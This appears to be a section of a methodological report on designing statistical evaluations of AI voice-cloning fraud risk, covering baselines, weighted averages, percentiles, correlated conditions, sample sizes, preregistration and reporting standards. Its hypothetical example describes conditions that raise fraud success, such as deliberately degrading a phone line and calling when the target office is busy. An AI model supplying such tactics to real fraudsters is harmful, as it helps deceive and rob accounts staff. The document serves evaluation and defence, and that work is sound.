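The baseline is best for comparing models because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how often lines are bad. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the population, because estimates for the population are more uncertain.

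NIST's distinction is only partly comparable. Its wider population contains questions like those already in the benchmark, whereas a bad line may affect people in ways that results from a clear line don't show. No statistical model can estimate the other seven rows of the table from the baseline alone.

**Estimating harm.** Expected losses equal the number of fraudulent calls people answer, times the average success rate, times the average loss. In this example, using the 20% baseline rate instead of the average would overstate losses by about 30%.

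The accuracy of the average depends on its weights. With 290 people in each row, chance would move the average by about two points either way. If the director could answer on 60% of calls instead of 80%, the average would rise by nearly four points, from 15% to 19%. Statistical methods can correct for a known difference between the laboratory and real use, and *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops one for ratings of AI output. But correcting the weights can't provide a success rate for conditions nobody tested.

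Fraudsters also don't ring at random, so an average over ordinary calls can badly understate how often they succeed. Suppose a fraudster adds noise to every call and rings only when the office is busy. In the table, the director is unreachable in a third of busy periods, so the fraudster's average success rate is ⅓ × 45% + ⅔ × 30%, or 35%, which is more than twice the average for ordinary calls. An estimate of harm should therefore use the conditions under which fraudsters ring, as far as anyone knows them.

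A high percentile is more useful than an average for deciding on safeguards, because a safeguard has to work at the moments attackers choose. Suppose the company appoints a deputy who always answers when the director can't. The average falls only from 15.4% to 12.8%, but the 95th percentile falls from 45% to 30%. Someone who looked only at the average might decide the deputy wasn't worth paying for.

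A developer deciding whether to require proof of consent before cloning a voice should also look at the results under the hardest conditions. To see how much the new system adds, the developer also needs the older tool's results under those same conditions.

The choice of percentile is a convention. With only eight combinations, a small change in the percentile can also change the result a lot. In this example, the 94th percentile would be 30% instead of 45%. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* describes its scoring rules as a transparent procedure, not a validated measuring instrument. This also applies to a 95th percentile, so evaluators should choose it before they see the results and show the rows on either side of it.

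### Worst cases that never happen together

An evaluator who sets every condition to its worst value may be testing a call that hardly ever occurs. If three conditions are independent and each takes its worst value in one call in 20, all three do so together in one call in 8,000.

Risk analysts call this compounded conservatism. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) finds that when a risk is the product of several independent inputs, using a high percentile for every input gives an even higher percentile of the risk. If three inputs vary equally and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives the 99.8th percentile of the product.

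This objection holds for independent conditions, but the clerk's tend to occur together. The director may travel at the end of the quarter, when the office is busiest, and ring from airports. In the table, 24% of calls have a bad line, 36% come during heavy work and 20% come when nobody can ring the director back. All three coincide on 6% of calls, compared with the 1.7% expected if they were unrelated.

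Assuming the conditions are independent would lower the average only from 15.4% to 15.0%, but it would lower the 95th percentile from 45% to 30%. An evaluator therefore has to find out which conditions occur together to estimate a high percentile, although separate estimates for each condition are enough for the average.

When there are many conditions, the evaluator can use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer randomly draws perhaps 10,000 sets of conditions and calculates S for each. The EPA notes that analysts usually treat the inputs as independent but can link them. Linking them is essential in the fraud test.

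The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) offers a sensible rule for how extreme a scenario should be. Its planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They also assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much faster. Estimates of how fraudsters behave probably need updating at least every two years.

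If an attacker can create a condition, it doesn't matter how often that condition normally occurs. A poor phone line counts as plausible even in an office where the phones always work, because the caller can degrade the line himself. But he can't as easily stop the director from answering the phone, so how often the director misses calls still matters.

### When conditions change the ranking of two models

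Comparing models at the baseline could mislead if a different model would deceive more people on a real phone call. Suppose cloning system A deceives 30% of people on a clear line and system B deceives 20%. The table shows three invented effects of a bad line.

| Effect of the bad line | A on the bad line | B on the bad line | More successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 15 points to both | 45% | 35% | A |
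| Makes people equally readier to accept either voice | 52% | 40% | A |
| Adds 5 points to A and 25 to B | 35% | 45% | B |

If a bad line adds the same amount to both percentages, A keeps its ten-point lead in any mixture of clear and bad lines. In the middle row, the listeners' criterion shifts by 0.58, about as much as it did with restaurant noise in the 2021 listening test, and their sensitivity stays the same. The two percentages then rise by slightly different amounts, but A must still come out ahead. The ranking reverses only in the last row, where the line affects the two systems differently enough to cancel A's lead.

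Even then, A does better on average unless at least half of all calls have a bad line. If w is the share of calls with a bad line, A averages 30 + 5w and B averages 20 + 25w, which are equal when w is 0.5.

Hiding flaws in B's voice could help B catch up with A but not overtake it. B could overtake A only if the line also made A perform worse. For example, A's speech recognition might fail in the noise, so that A answers the wrong question. This could happen in a live call but not in a test with recorded clips.

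Changing the conditions of a test can change the size of one persuader's lead without reversing it. The AI outperformed human persuaders on all ten policy issues that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, though its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. A limit on message length and speed did remove the AI's lead over coached debaters, but that limit applied only to the AI. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore look first for conditions that hamper only one of them, such as a delay on the line that makes a slow model miss its turn to speak.

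### How many people the test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%. Each arm, meaning the group of people who get one version of a condition, needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290 people.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The two arms need about 580 people in total. The same people can be used to test all three conditions if the evaluator divides them evenly among the eight combinations, because half will then have a bad line, half a heavy workload and half a chance to ring back.

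Finding out whether a bad line affects busy people more takes a much larger test than measuring its average effect. Suppose the line raises approvals from 20% to 25% among people with little to do, and from 20% to 35% among busy people. Its average effect is 10 points. The interaction, the difference between the two effects, is also 10 points (15 − 5).

Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, give the variance of an interaction as

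4σ² / [q(1 − q)N]

where σ² is the variance of individual outcomes, N is the total number of people and q is the share of them in one of the two workload groups. With an even split, this equals 16σ²/N, while the variance of the average effect is 4σ²/N. The evaluator therefore needs four times as many people in total, about 2,320, to measure the interaction as precisely. With only 580, the test would detect it about 29% of the time.

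The fourfold rule applies when the interaction is the same size as the average effect. If the bad line had no effect on people with little to do but raised approvals among busy people by 20 points, the average effect would still be 10 points but the interaction would be 20, so about 580 people would be enough.

It is better to split participants evenly between conditions and apply the real frequency of each condition afterwards, when calculating the average. If only a tenth of participants had a heavy workload, the evaluator would need 2.8 times as many people to measure the interaction as with an even split. The evaluator can't assign people's years of experience, but can recruit a fixed number from each experience group. In Reichmann and colleagues' simulations, such quotas kept power at 80%, though the evaluator may have to turn volunteers away.

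*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-positive limit of 0.5% for new claims, but allows a looser limit for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. The stricter limit would raise the requirement to about 490 people per arm, or about 3,900 in total for the interaction. Online studies of manipulation have recruited more people than this, but finding thousands of accounts staff would be much harder.

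The evaluator could save money by starting with 580 people across all eight combinations, then recruiting more only for the conditions that seem to matter. Testing only the easiest and hardest combinations first would be riskier, because a heavy workload might make people ignore the call, which could cancel the effect of a bad line.

Small groups also make the worst case look worse than it is. If the true success rate were 20% for every combination, the highest of the eight measured rates, each from a group of about 73 people, would still average around 27%. The evaluator should therefore repeat the hardest combination with new participants before using it to set a threshold. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings.

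Some researchers reject this approach altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a protocol on volunteers, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for studies of how AI improves people's abilities. It argues that a detailed description of how people use the system is more valuable, because regulators don't currently face a yes-or-no decision.

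Description would help in the fraud test too. Interviews could reveal that clerks didn't ring back because they were afraid of annoying the director, which a success rate wouldn't show. But a developer with a threshold has to decide whether a model has reached it, and a few interviews can't establish whether 20% or 45% of clerks would pay. It makes more sense to watch and interview a small group first, use what they say to choose the conditions, and then run the large test.

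### Agreeing on the conditions beforehand

Realistic settings can make results harder to compare, because each evaluator may simulate a busy office differently. Gupta and colleagues describe this problem in research on weapons, where studies differ in their participants, baselines, scoring and decision rules. Standards for AI evaluation are also new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

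A common baseline solves much of the problem. Every evaluation would include a test under the same conditions, with a clear phone line, a light workload and no ringing back. Results under these conditions would be comparable between laboratories and from year to year, and each evaluator could add the conditions relevant to a particular harm.

The International Network says evaluators should score every model's output by the same rules but may use different prompts to get the best from each model. In a fraud test, the participants' conditions should be the same for every model, as the scoring rules are. Systems A and B can each use the script that suits them, but both should call people who are equally busy, over the same phone line.

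A harder problem is that evaluators can choose conditions to get the result they want. From the same eight hypothetical results, a developer could accurately report that its system deceives 8% of people, while a researcher looking for attention could just as accurately report 45%.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, prevents them from picking a row afterwards. The plan should list the conditions, their levels, the weights for the average, the percentile and the threshold. But preregistration doesn't stop a developer from choosing favourable conditions for the plan. According to the guidelines for randomised trials, it also adds credibility only if researchers follow the plan and report any departures from it.

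A public institute or a group of developers could therefore set standard conditions, so that no company chooses its own. The baseline would be public, but the exact settings for some of the harder conditions could stay private until after the test. The International Network similarly advises keeping benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them.

A fixed set will also go out of date. If nearly every clone comes to pass for the director on a clear line, the baseline will no longer separate good systems from better ones, which is called saturation. Evaluators would then need a harder baseline, perhaps a longer call in which the participant asks questions only the director could answer. Running both baselines for a year would preserve the comparison with earlier models.

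### Publishing the settings

No existing standard covers everything an evaluator should report about a test like this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes human studies as closer to real risks than benchmarks, but doesn't yet include every detail that evaluators may need to report about them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a broader list of questions about which threats, actors and conditions of use a test covers, which groups and settings it represents poorly, and what the evaluator gave up for the sake of cost or control.

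For the cloned voice, the answers would include the codec and packet loss rate, the number of invoices, how participants learned the director's voice, and who answered when they rang back. They should also include the conditions that stayed constant, for instance that nobody had warned the participants about cloned voices and that none of them risked losing a job.

The guidelines for randomised trials provide a template for stating a finding with its population, comparison and limits. With the invented results filled in, it might read: "Among 2,320 UK accounts staff in a simulated work session, a poor mobile line raised approvals of a request in a director's cloned voice by 12 points (95% interval 9 to 16), compared with a clear line. We have not tested staff whose company has trained them to expect cloned voices."

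The evaluator should publish the success rate for every combination, even if the headline result is a single summary figure. A company whose director is often away could then use its own phone logs to weight the eight rates and calculate an average for its staff.
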